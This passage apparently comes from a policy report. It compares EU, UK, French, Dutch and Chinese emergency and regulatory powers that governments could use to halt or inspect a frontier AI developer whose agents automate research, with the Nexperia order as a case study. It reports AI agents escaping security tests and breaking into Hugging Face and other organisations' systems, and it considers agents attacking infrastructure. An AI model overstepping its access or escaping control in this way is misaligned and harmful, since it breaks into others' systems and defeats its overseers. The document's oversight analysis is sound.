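Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can ask for access to the model weights, the source code, the machines that host the model and everything the provider's own employees can see. They can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record what they do. But if a provider refused access, the Commission could only fine it. A provider with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined at most €1.5 billion, which it might pay if it thought its next model was worth far more.

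Fines also take time, because a provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. In urgent cases, the same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings. The Commission must find a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that on first examination shows an infringement. The regulation's only example is keeping a model off the market. A developer could object that the Commission gave itself this power, since Article 101 authorises it only to set procedures and safeguards for imposing fines.

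### Research before release

The hypothetical developer would first argue that the Act does not cover its model. Article 2(8), in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. The developer has never released its model, and the agents that run on it only do research.

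The Commission could reply that using a finished model to run a company's experiments is a use of that model, not research on it. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, thinks the Act arguably applies once a company deploys a system internally. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes a company's "own use in the Union", which could cover a laboratory running its agents on machines in Paris. The hypothetical developer's agents run in the United States and the Gulf, so the Commission would need another connection to the Union, such as Europeans using the agents' output.

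The AI Act's preamble supports arguments both for and against covering models that a company uses only internally. One sentence exempts a company's own model when it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights, but the next sentence keeps models with systemic risk under the relevant duties in all cases. Under European Commission guidance, providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which also supports broad coverage. A developer that never planned to offer the model in the Union could still argue that it had nothing to notify.

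The Act also leaves national security to member states and excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a European defence ministry took over a model and ran it only for those purposes, the Commission could not supervise that use.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show compliance, deals with internal use more directly. Companies that sign it agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They also agree to protect unreleased weights from theft, including by insiders, and to guard against a model copying itself outside their systems. Their report to the AI Office on each model should cover how that model is used to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the report is due when the company places the model on the market, so a developer might never have to submit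 one for a model it kept for research. The Commission could ask about the agents' role once the developer released something they had helped to build, which might be months after the warning.

### The first requests for information

The Commission has so far used only the first of its four steps. Its most important inquiry concerns two sets of incidents in which AI agents escaped from security tests. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies briefed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Financial Express.

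The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. Developers of some of the most advanced models received separate questions about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor their models' use.

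Euronews reported on 14 October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the Commission's requests, and that the AI Office had considered the documents they had voluntarily supplied to be insufficient (cited in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed the requests that day without naming the companies. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Commission had found no infringement, and it is not publicly known whether it sent the two companies simple requests or formal decisions.

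Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, say the current rules do not cover research, testing or development. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier disagrees, and told AFP that the Commission can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the Union's internal market (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* similarly said that the rules do not apply during testing, but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

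The Commission's interpretation would not help much in the invented case, even if a court accepted it. The developer's agents are doing their assigned work on the developer's own machines. Nothing has escaped and nobody in Europe has been harmed, so the Commission would have to wait for the kind of incident that a halt is meant to prevent.

A qualified alert from the scientific panel about automated research may be a better starting point. It would give the AI Office a recognised reason to evaluate the model, though the developer could still contest whether the Act covered it. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss of control and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.

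The AI Office has about 125 staff, which Benifei considers far too few. AFP reports that the Union took months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos for testing after the US export control order in June. If Washington sent the invented developer a similar order, complying could prevent it from giving European evaluators the access they had demanded.

### Emergency laws for markets and shortages

Officials might consider four other Union instruments in a crisis. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, decides on three of them after the Commission makes a proposal. It votes by qualified majority, normally at least 55 percent of the states representing at least 65 percent of the population, so no single government has a veto.

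| Instrument | Who decides | What it allows | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act | Council, for up to six months at a time | Limits on border restrictions, information requests, requests to put crisis-related orders first | A sudden event that seriously harms the single market and disrupts free movement or supply chains |
| Crisis stage of the Chips Act | Council, for up to twelve months | Information requests, priority orders to certain chip factories, joint purchasing | A chip shortage that seriously harms critical sectors |
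| Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU | Council, without a vote in Parliament | "Measures appropriate to the economic situation", including financial aid | Serious economic difficulties, especially in supply |
| Article 347 of the same treaty | A member state, which must consult the others | Departures from single-market rules | War, a threat of war, serious internal disturbances or certain peacekeeping obligations |

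Lawmakers wrote the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, after governments closed borders and blocked mask exports during the coronavirus pandemic. A report about experiments inside a company would not meet the Act's definition of a crisis because it does not disrupt transport or supplies. A cyberattack by the agents on European ports might meet it. The Act would then help officials obtain scarce goods, though companies could decline priority requests if they gave reasons.

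The Chips Act responds to shortages, a weakness it shares with the allocation power in the US Defense Production Act. Its priority orders go to chip factories, mainly those that have received a special status or public support. It gives the Commission no power over accelerators that a developer already owns.

Article 122 is much more flexible. In 2020 the Council used it as the basis for €100 billion in loans to help governments support workers on reduced hours, and for a €750 billion recovery fund. In 2022, after Russia cut gas supplies, the Council adopted a regulation that set a target of reducing gas use by 15 percent and allowed the Council to make the target compulsory. It did so 16 days after the Commission proposed the regulation. Later that year the Council capped some electricity producers' revenues and required states to levy a charge on fossil fuel companies' surplus profits.

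These precedents show that the Council can impose heavy burdens on private companies within weeks. In December 2025 it also used Article 122 to prohibit transfers of Russian central bank assets held in the Union, outvoting Hungary and Slovakia. Banning certain training runs, or the rental of European computers to a developer that refused inspection, would be a similar measure.

The difficulty with using Article 122 is that the Council would have to connect automated research to the economic situation, for example by showing that an uncontrolled model threatened banks or power supplies. If ministers mainly feared losing control of AI, an affected developer could argue that they were making safety policy without Parliament. Parliament sued the Council in 2025 over its use of Article 122 for a €150 billion defence loan programme.

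Article 347 gives a government a defence if its use of existing national emergency powers breaks single-market rules, but it creates no new powers. A warning alone is not a war or a serious internal disturbance, though rioting or an AI attack on essential services might qualify. The Commission or another member state can challenge improper use of the article before the Court of Justice. In 1994 the Commission challenged Greece's embargo on what is now North Macedonia, and the Court refused to suspend the embargo while the case continued.

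### Possession and policing

National officials would have to carry out an EU decision to halt research at a European data centre. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state and do not affect national systems of property ownership. Europol, the EU's police agency, can share intelligence and support investigations but cannot arrest anyone or use force. Commission inspectors can search a company in a competition case, but they rely on national police if the company refuses them entry. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act do not give the Commission a comparable power to search a model provider's premises.

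Member states do have laws for taking control of companies and property. To test them, suppose the invented developer also rented 20,000 accelerators at a site in Europe.

### The Nexperia order

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, used one such law to issue an order against Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen that belongs to the Chinese electronics group Wingtech. The law, the Goods Availability Act of 1952, is meant to keep essential goods available in an emergency. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers need in huge numbers, and the government feared that the company's technology, money and production would move abroad.

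The order could last up to a year. It barred Nexperia and its subsidiaries from changing their assets, intellectual property, operations or staff without the minister's approval, and let him block or reverse decisions he considered harmful. It did not transfer Wingtech's shares to the state or appoint new managers, and ordinary production could continue.

Wingtech lost control of Nexperia through a separate court case. Nexperia executives brought the case to the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears company disputes. On 1 October the court suspended Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's founder. It later put the voting rights of almost all Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management.

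China responded on 4 October by banning exports of certain products from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which finished about 70 percent of its chips. Several carmakers warned that they might have to stop production, and Honda cut output in North America. Nexperia's Chinese units also stopped following instructions from its headquarters in Nijmegen. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026), Nexperia accused the units of refusing to pay for delivered wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, and of opening unauthorised bank accounts.

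After talks with Beijing, which let supplies resume, Karremans suspended the order on 19 November 2025, 50 days after issuing it, but the court measures remained. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into how Nexperia had been managed. In May Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in China for 8 billion yuan, and a court in Dongguan froze up to 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets until August 2029, as reported in The Standard's *Chinese court freezes 2.14 bln yuan of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* (2026).

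Nexperia then sued Wingtech and three other defendants in Amsterdam for $2 billion, alleging that they built a rival supply chain in China, according to Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*. The court-appointed managers have proposed letting Wingtech keep the Chinese operations while outside investors take a majority of the rest. Wingtech rejected that plan as expropriation in substance, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times.

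On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber imposed further provisional measures, including a requirement that Wingtech withdraw certain claims in China. Penalties for disobeying can reach €300 million. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)).

An order like Karremans's would help secure the hypothetical developer's Dutch site. Within a day of receiving the warning, the minister could forbid the company to move machines or model weights, or to replace the staff who guard them. He would have a weaker case for stopping the experiments, because the Goods Availability Act exists to keep goods available and the Nexperia order allowed normal business to continue. A developer could also argue that a data centre provides services rather than goods.

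The dispute also shows that a national order has little effect at a company's foreign sites if managers there refuse to obey it. Nexperia's head office lost control of its Chinese factories within weeks, and a Gulf data centre with its host government's support could likewise stop obeying its head office.

### Requisition in France

French law comes closer to what a government would need after a warning. Since a reform in August 2023, the Defence Code has let the government requisition people, companies, property and services by decree in the Council of Ministers, even in peacetime. The requisition must be necessary to counter a current or foreseeable threat to, among other things, activities essential to the life of the nation or the protection of the population. A credible warning about a dangerous model could count as a foreseeable threat.

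The French power over people could be especially valuable because, unlike the American seizure laws, it would let the government order engineers in France to keep working, at least long enough to secure the weights and shut down the agents safely. Officials who wanted to leave the machines switched off would have to argue that taking them out of use was itself necessary to counter the threat. The French wording makes that argument easier than the American statutes do.

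French prefects, who represent the central government locally, have a separate power to requisition property, services and the people needed to operate them when ordinary means are no longer enough to deal with an urgent threat to public order or safety. In October 2022 prefects used it to make some striking workers return to fuel depots. A prefect might use it to disconnect a data centre whose AI agents were attacking a hospital, but would find it harder to justify using it against experiments that had not yet endangered anyone.

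A developer could quickly challenge the use of either power by asking an administrative judge to protect a fundamental freedom, such as the freedom to conduct a business. The judge should normally rule within 48 hours. The judge would examine whether the requisition was necessary and proportionate, so officials would need evidence about what the agents at the French site were doing, not only about the company's research in the United States. The government would also owe compensation under French law and perhaps under the EU Charter's property rules.

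## United Kingdom powers

In an emergency, Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers make temporary regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do. Ministers don't need a shortage, a foreign owner or a released product to use this power. No government has ever used Part 2. The other British laws that might apply to a frontier developer cover narrower subjects, such as company takeovers, cyber security, exports and patents.

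### The Civil Contingencies Act

The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to its security. A threat to human welfare must involve at least one of the harms the Act lists, which include loss of life, injury, damage to property, and disruption to communications, health services, or supplies of money, food, water or energy. The event can take place abroad.

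The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* allows emergency regulations to be made without a declaration of emergency. The monarch makes them on ministers' advice, or a senior minister makes them alone if waiting for the monarch would cause serious delay. An emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur, the regulations must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some part of it, and the need for them must be urgent. Whoever makes the regulations must also be satisfied that they are proportionate and compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights.

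Regulations can ban specified activities, restrict movement, suspend other statutes, and requisition, confiscate or destroy property with or without compensation. If the hypothetical developer had a data centre in Britain, ministers could stop its experiments, occupy the building or delete the copy of the model weights held there. They would not have to rely on strained readings of supply laws, as the American government would to order a halt.

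Emergency regulations cannot impose military conscription, ban strikes, change criminal procedure, or amend Part 2 or the Human Rights Act. The only offences they can create are disobeying the regulations and obstructing people who carry them out, with a maximum prison sentence of three months. A sentence that short is a weak deterrent for a company that thinks it is about to overtake its rivals, so officials might prefer to take control of its computers.

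Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, and they lapse after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The developer could challenge them in court immediately, whether or not Parliament approves them, and a judge could quash them if they did not meet the Act's conditions or breached human rights.

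### Why ministers did not use it in 2020

The coronavirus pandemic clearly threatened human life on a large scale, but ministers imposed the lockdowns in England under a public health statute of 1984 rather than the Civil Contingencies Act. For other powers, they asked Parliament to pass the Coronavirus Act, which it did in less than a week in March 2020. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then leader of the House of Commons, told MPs that the government had known about the problem for too long to rely safely on the Civil Contingencies Act.

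Some legal scholars disagreed, since the Act does not require an emergency to be unexpected. They also pointed out that using the Act would have given Parliament more control, because the public health regulations could run for weeks before MPs voted on them. Ministers had little reason to choose the more demanding law when another was available.

Ministers may again prefer a new Act after an AI warning. On Saturday 12 April 2025, Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in a single day because ministers feared that British Steel's Chinese owner would shut its blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. The Act lets ministers order a steelmaker to keep its equipment running and take over the equipment if the company refuses. Courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a similar law on AI research would be safer from challenge than emergency regulations. But a bill to stop certain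 AI experiments would be harder to draft overnight than the steel bill, which dealt with a few known furnaces.

### Whether a warning is an emergency

One way to test the Act's definition is to apply it to a recent warning from the government's own experts. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026), the official body that evaluates frontier models, told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this trend was accelerating. The prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reported that the institute believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it,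 though it was "highly uncertain".

Government lawyers could argue that such a letter describes an emergency before anyone is hurt. The Act covers a "situation" that threatens damage or "may cause" loss of life, so automated research could itself be an emergency that is already occurring. Ministers can also make regulations to prevent an emergency's effects, which would make little sense if they had to wait for those effects.

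A developer would answer that this reading turns every serious long-term risk into an emergency, including climate change. Before anyone died, the agents would have to build a much more capable model, its owner would have to lose control of it, and the model would have to do something lethal. The institute did not say whether or when this would happen. Burnham's response might also count against the government, because he announced a cabinet committee and a plan for an international agreement, not emergency regulations.

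The government has a reasonable case on the definition, but urgency would be harder to show. A judge would probably accept a finding that an unreleased model could attack hospitals and might escape within weeks. Without more specific evidence, the institute's letter would be a poor basis for shutting a company down. That basis would weaken over time, because a developer could argue, as Rees-Mogg did about the pandemic, that ministers had known long enough to go to Parliament.

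### Takeovers and licences

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers "call in" an acquisition, which means reviewing it for national security risks. Buyers must notify the government before taking more than 25 percent of a company that does specified work in certain sensitive sectors, including AI. Ministers can also call in smaller deals that give the buyer material influence over a company's policy, and purchases or licences of assets. Assets include land, equipment, source code, algorithms and trade secrets, so a licence to use model weights could qualify.

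An interim order can stop the parties from undermining a review while it is under way, for example by handing over technology. A final order can impose conditions, block the deal or reverse it. Breaking either kind of order is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. In July 2022 ministers used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. That November they ordered Nexperia, later the subject of the Dutch order, to sell most of a chip factory it had bought in Wales.

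Ministers can use any of these powers only if they reasonably suspect that someone has gained, or is about to gain, control of a company or an asset. The security risk must come from that change of control. If the hypothetical developer's ownership stayed the same while its agents took over its experiments, ministers would have no transaction to call in. Officials could look for a deal from the previous five years, but they normally have only six months to act after learning of one.

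However, a frontier developer makes many transactions, such as raising money, licensing models and renting new machines, and gaining the right to use equipment can count as acquiring an asset. Ministers could perhaps call in a lease of new accelerators and make inspections a condition of approving it. They would have to argue that the extra computing power created the danger. Intervening in this way might limit how fast the research grew, but it would not stop experiments already running.

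### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the bill most relevant to data centres, was still before Parliament at the end of November 2026. Ministers introduced it in November 2025, it went from the Commons to the Lords in June 2026, and MPs debated it again in November. On 30 November Burnham promised that the government "will pass" it and said ministers would table another amendment, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

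The bill would extend Britain's cyber security rules for essential services to data centres with an IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains that the rules would cover foreign operators who deliver the service in Britain, and that Ofcom, the communications regulator, would enforce them. At the 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator assumed earlier, a private site would reach the higher threshold with a little over 7,000 accelerators, so almost any site used for frontier training would qualify. The operator would have to manage risks to its systems and report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it would not have to report what its own researchers were doing.

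Part 4 of the bill would let a minister give binding directions to regulated companies when national security requires it. Under the bill as introduced, companies that did not comply could be fined up to £17 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The power is meant for threats to the computer systems behind essential services. A minister could probably use it to make a data centre isolate AI agents that were attacking the electricity grid, but using it to halt successful AI research on computers that were working properly would be much harder to justify.

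MPs also worried about secrecy. In February a minister told the Commons committee on the bill that Parliament would have some way to scrutinise even redacted directions. The Conservative MP Ben Spencer later complained that the minister had written "something slightly different" in a letter, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026).

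### Proposals for a kill switch

Some MPs wanted an explicit power to shut AI down. Labour MP *Alex Sobel's amendment* would have let ministers create "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during an AI emergency. The powers were intended for a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. Data centres would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, and operators could have challenged an order in the High Court.

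The government did not endorse Sobel's proposal. In the Lords it rejected a similar amendment from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* gives the government's other reason, that blocking models in Britain would not stop people elsewhere from building or misusing them. Both objections are fair for a popular model that runs on foreign servers, but they are weaker for dangerous research at a particular British site. Intervening there would at least stop the work at that site and might give officials time to examine it.

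Ministers sought information instead. On 19 October they tabled an amendment on AI-related cyber incidents, with secondary legislation and an industry consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Commentators disagree about how much power the amendment would give the government. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the government could inspect developers anywhere in the world and make them test their models. A developer could come under the rules as a "critical supplier" if, for example, a British energy company used its model. Smith fears that the powers would delay British access to foreign models, on which the country depends.

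Miller, the technology chief of an AI security company, says in *Cyber security* that the amendment does too little. According to Miller, it lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident, but leaves companies to report near misses voluntarily. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

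The amendment would be of little use in the invented case on either account, because there has been no incident and the developer does not supply the unreleased model to anyone. Officials might be able to rely on a different model that the developer sells in Britain, but they would have to argue that questions about the developer's private research were relevant to that product.

### Prerogative, exports and patents

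Ministers still have some emergency powers under the royal prerogative. In 1982 the government used it to requisition merchant ships for the Falklands War, and in 1987 the Court of Appeal accepted that the prerogative includes a power to keep the peace. But ministers cannot use it to create a criminal offence, and since the *De Keyser* ruling they cannot use it to avoid the limits in a statute on the same subject. A developer would argue that the Civil Contingencies Act is such a statute. Ministers might be able to use the prerogative to defend a data centre against an armed attack, but it is a doubtful basis for a halt order in peacetime.

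Under the Export Control Act 2002, ministers can require a licence for sending listed goods, software or technology abroad, including electronically. The British lists have not traditionally included general-purpose model weights, so ministers would probably have to add them. The Act also protects communication "in the ordinary course of scientific research" unless restricting it is necessary. Britain has no general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule, so a foreign researcher in London can normally see controlled technology without a licence.

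The Patents Act 1977 gives the government two relevant powers, but neither can stop research. Officials can order secrecy for a patent application if publishing it might harm national security or public safety, a slightly broader test than the American one. "Crown use" lets the government, or a company it authorises, use a patented invention without the owner's consent in return for payment. As in the United States, a developer can avoid both powers by keeping its work as trade secrets. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an AI system cannot be named as an inventor.

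### Researchers in London, computers abroad

Suppose the invented developer has no data centres in Britain, but 500 of its researchers work in London and direct agents running in its American and Gulf data centres.

Emergency regulations could forbid the researchers to start new experiments and let officials search the office. Taking these steps first could make matters worse, because the agents abroad would keep working while their supervisors were locked out. Ministers would do better to order the London staff to stop the agents remotely and save the records before leaving their desks. That would work only if the staff had the necessary access and managers abroad did not restart the agents. The staff could also strike, which emergency regulations cannot forbid.

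Export controls might be more useful in Britain than in the United States. An American export licence requirement would not cover experiments run on American machines, but researchers in London have to send their code abroad to run it. If ministers added that code to the control list, they would need a licence to continue. This effect would shrink as automation increased, because code that AI agents write on machines in the Gulf is not exported from Britain. A researcher who sends those agents a one-line instruction may not be exporting controlled technology either.

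The investment law would help only if the developer tried to move its rights in the research out of the London company. Ministers could call in that transfer for review even if both companies belonged to the same group, and weights stored abroad can be covered by the law if people use them for work in Britain. The cyber bill would help even less, because it is doubtful that a foreign data centre serving its owner's staff provides a service in Britain.

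### No bill on frontier AI

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. By late 2026 the government had not published a bill, and its AI update of 7 September listed none. However, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that month that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

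On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. It had heard in February that at least 13 British regulators deal with AI but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). In the Lords, Lord Tarassenko sought statutory powers for the AI Security Institute and Lord Birt proposed a single cyber regulator. Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK* reports that the government resisted the idea of a single regulator.

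Burnham did not announce a frontier AI bill after the institute's letter. He called for an international "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. In the meantime, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluating their models. Companies can decline this help.

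## China's powers to direct or halt AI research

Chinese law gives officials wide powers to close premises and stop the use of equipment in an emergency. Officials can also direct companies without relying on any statute. The Communist Party leads the government, the legislature and the courts, so a company would rarely question the legal basis of an instruction from senior officials. The statutes still affect which office acts, what it can order in writing and when it owes compensation.

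The invented developer has no site in China, so the example for Chinese law is a Chinese company in the same position, with its main data centres in China and the rest in the Gulf.

### Security and emergency law

The National Security Law of 2015 is the broadest of these statutes. Article 59, as translated in DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2015), provides for security reviews of foreign investment, key technologies and "other major affairs and activities" that may affect national security. Automated AI research could easily fall into that last category. When a major event endangers national security, Article 63 requires central departments and local governments to start their emergency plans under the direction of the Central National Security Commission, a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs. Article 79 requires companies to cooperate. But Article 63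 requires officials to take control measures "according to the law" without listing any, so they would need another statute to direct or halt research.

The Emergency Response Law, which the legislature revised in 2024, contains such orders. It covers natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and public security incidents that happen suddenly and "cause or may potentially cause serious social harm", in the translation in Lexis China's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024). The final Chinese text, which Wei (2024) sets beside the earlier drafts, gives officials different powers at different stages:

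- Before an incident, once a government has issued one of the two highest alerts, Article 67 lets local governments close or restrict places that are vulnerable to the expected harm.

- After a natural disaster, accident or public health incident, Article 73 lets the government in charge ban the use of equipment, close premises and suspend business activities that could make the harm worse.

- After a public security incident, Article 74 lets it control buildings, equipment and the electricity supply in a particular area.

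Article 73 describes a halt order almost exactly, and any county government or higher authority leading the response could issue one. But it would be difficult to use in the hypothetical case because no accident has happened yet. Article 67 is a poor fit because it concerns places vulnerable to a danger, and the data centre is the source of the danger. Officials could still use Article 83 to demand any information they need for emergency response.

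The law sets no maximum length for these measures, but a government that starts an emergency response must state how long it expects the response to last and end the measures once the threat is under control. The penalties are mild. Under Article 98, officials first order a company that disobeys to correct its conduct, and impose an administrative penalty only if serious consequences follow.

If these powers were not enough, either the State Council (China's cabinet) or the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, depending on the area covered, could declare a state of emergency. Officials could then restrict rights further. Chinese leaders did not declare a state of emergency during the coronavirus pandemic, which suggests that they can manage a severe crisis without one.

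### How official plans treat AI

In February 2025 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council published a new national emergency plan, which Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed in full. The plan includes AI safety in a long list of things officials should monitor, along with earthquakes, epidemics and unusual financial movements, but does not define an AI emergency.

The plan also classes cyber security, data security and information security incidents as accidents, and has the Party's central cyberspace office coordinate the response. If the company's agents broke into other computers, officials could therefore argue that an accident had occurred and use Article 73. A finding that the agents do most of the research would be harder to classify. In that case, officials might rely on two other passages, under which they can stop work and production where necessary during a warning period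 and should respond "decisively" to improbable but extreme dangers. But the plan requires such stoppages to follow the law, so it does not by itself fill the gap in the statute.

China's five-year plan of March 2026 calls for a "full life-cycle risk management system for AI" that would include safety monitoring and emergency response, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). The newsletter aisafetychina, in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, traces the wording to remarks Xi made to the Politburo in April 2025. Jiang (2025) reports in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025 also takes a life-cycle approach. The body that issued the framework is China's most influential AI standards body, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), but the framework is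 guidance, so a company would not break the law merely by ignoring it.

### Mobilisation, networks, data and exports

Officials could also consider five sets of rules with narrower triggers.

| Law | What sets it off | Who decides | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Defense Mobilization Law (2010) | A threat to sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Requisition of civilian property, control of sectors such as energy and information networks |
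| Cybersecurity Law (amended from January 2026) | A major public security incident | State Council | Temporary limits on network communications in a particular area |
| Data Security Law (2021) | Data processing that may affect national security | National regulators | A security review, whose decision is final |
| Export Control Law (2020) | Transfer of a controlled item abroad or to foreigners | Commerce ministry, with State Council approval for temporary controls | Licence requirements, including temporary controls for up to two years |
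| Technology export regulations | Export of a technology in the official catalogue | Commerce officials | A ban or a licence requirement |

The mobilisation law is the strongest of these and could be quick to use. If a threat is direct and requires an immediate response, Article 9 lets the State Council and the Central Military Commission act without waiting for the Standing Committee, though they must report to it at the same time. Officials could then requisition the data centres, but they would have to treat a company's research as a defence matter. That would be easier if they feared that a foreign military might steal the model.

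The Cybersecurity Law's 2026 amendments added an article on AI, but the article gives the government no power to stop research. It commits the state to supporting algorithm research and building computing infrastructure, and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. A network restriction under the same law would leave the machines inside each site running, as would the American power to close communication lines. A data security review could slow the research if it led to a ban on using important training data.

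Export controls in China, like those in the United States, would not stop research inside the country, since the company's Chinese staff could continue the experiments. Officials can add technologies to the export-control catalogue when it is politically useful. They added personalised recommendation technology in August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business.

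### Research that the public cannot use

China's best-known AI rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, do not cover the hypothetical case. In force since August 2023, they require providers of certain public services to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Article 2 excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering a service to the public in mainland China. The hypothetical company uses its agents only for its own work, so their model falls within this exclusion. The rules would apply to a chatbot if the company also sold one to the public there.

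Separate rules on ethics review, in force since December 2023, do cover research and development. An organisation doing ethically sensitive AI research must set up an ethics committee, and outside experts must review certain projects as well. These include projects to develop algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, or highly autonomous decision systems for uses that endanger safety or health. Officials could argue that a model that designs its successors needs outside review, and tell the company to pause until that review is complete. However, the rules do not mention automated research, and the company's own committee would carry out the first review.

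### Direction without a published order

Officials can influence unreleased research through the parts of a company that do need their approval. A developer that depends on income from a registered chatbot has good reason to accept officials' requests about its private experiments. The developer may also have state investors. In 2021 a state-backed firm acquired 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors.

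Chinese Communist Party rules also require a Party organisation in any company where at least three members work, and company law obliges companies to support that organisation's activities. A Party committee gives officials a way to pass on instructions and hear about problems, but it may know little about what thousands of AI research agents are doing.

Much of the evidence for unpublished instructions comes from anonymous sources. In September 2025 the Financial Times, citing such sources, reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip designed for China. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* gives a second-hand report that ByteDance and the AI developers Moonshot AI and StepFun must get government approval before accepting American capital. The chip report is more relevant because it describes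 officials controlling companies' compute without a public order.

American news outlets, citing unnamed sources, reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had advised leading AI researchers not to visit the United States, and that some employees of the developer DeepSeek could not travel freely. Such limits could keep knowledge of a model in China and ensure that the engineers who could shut it down safely remained available.

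### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan before it became a Singapore company in 2025 and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought the company in late December for about $2 billion.

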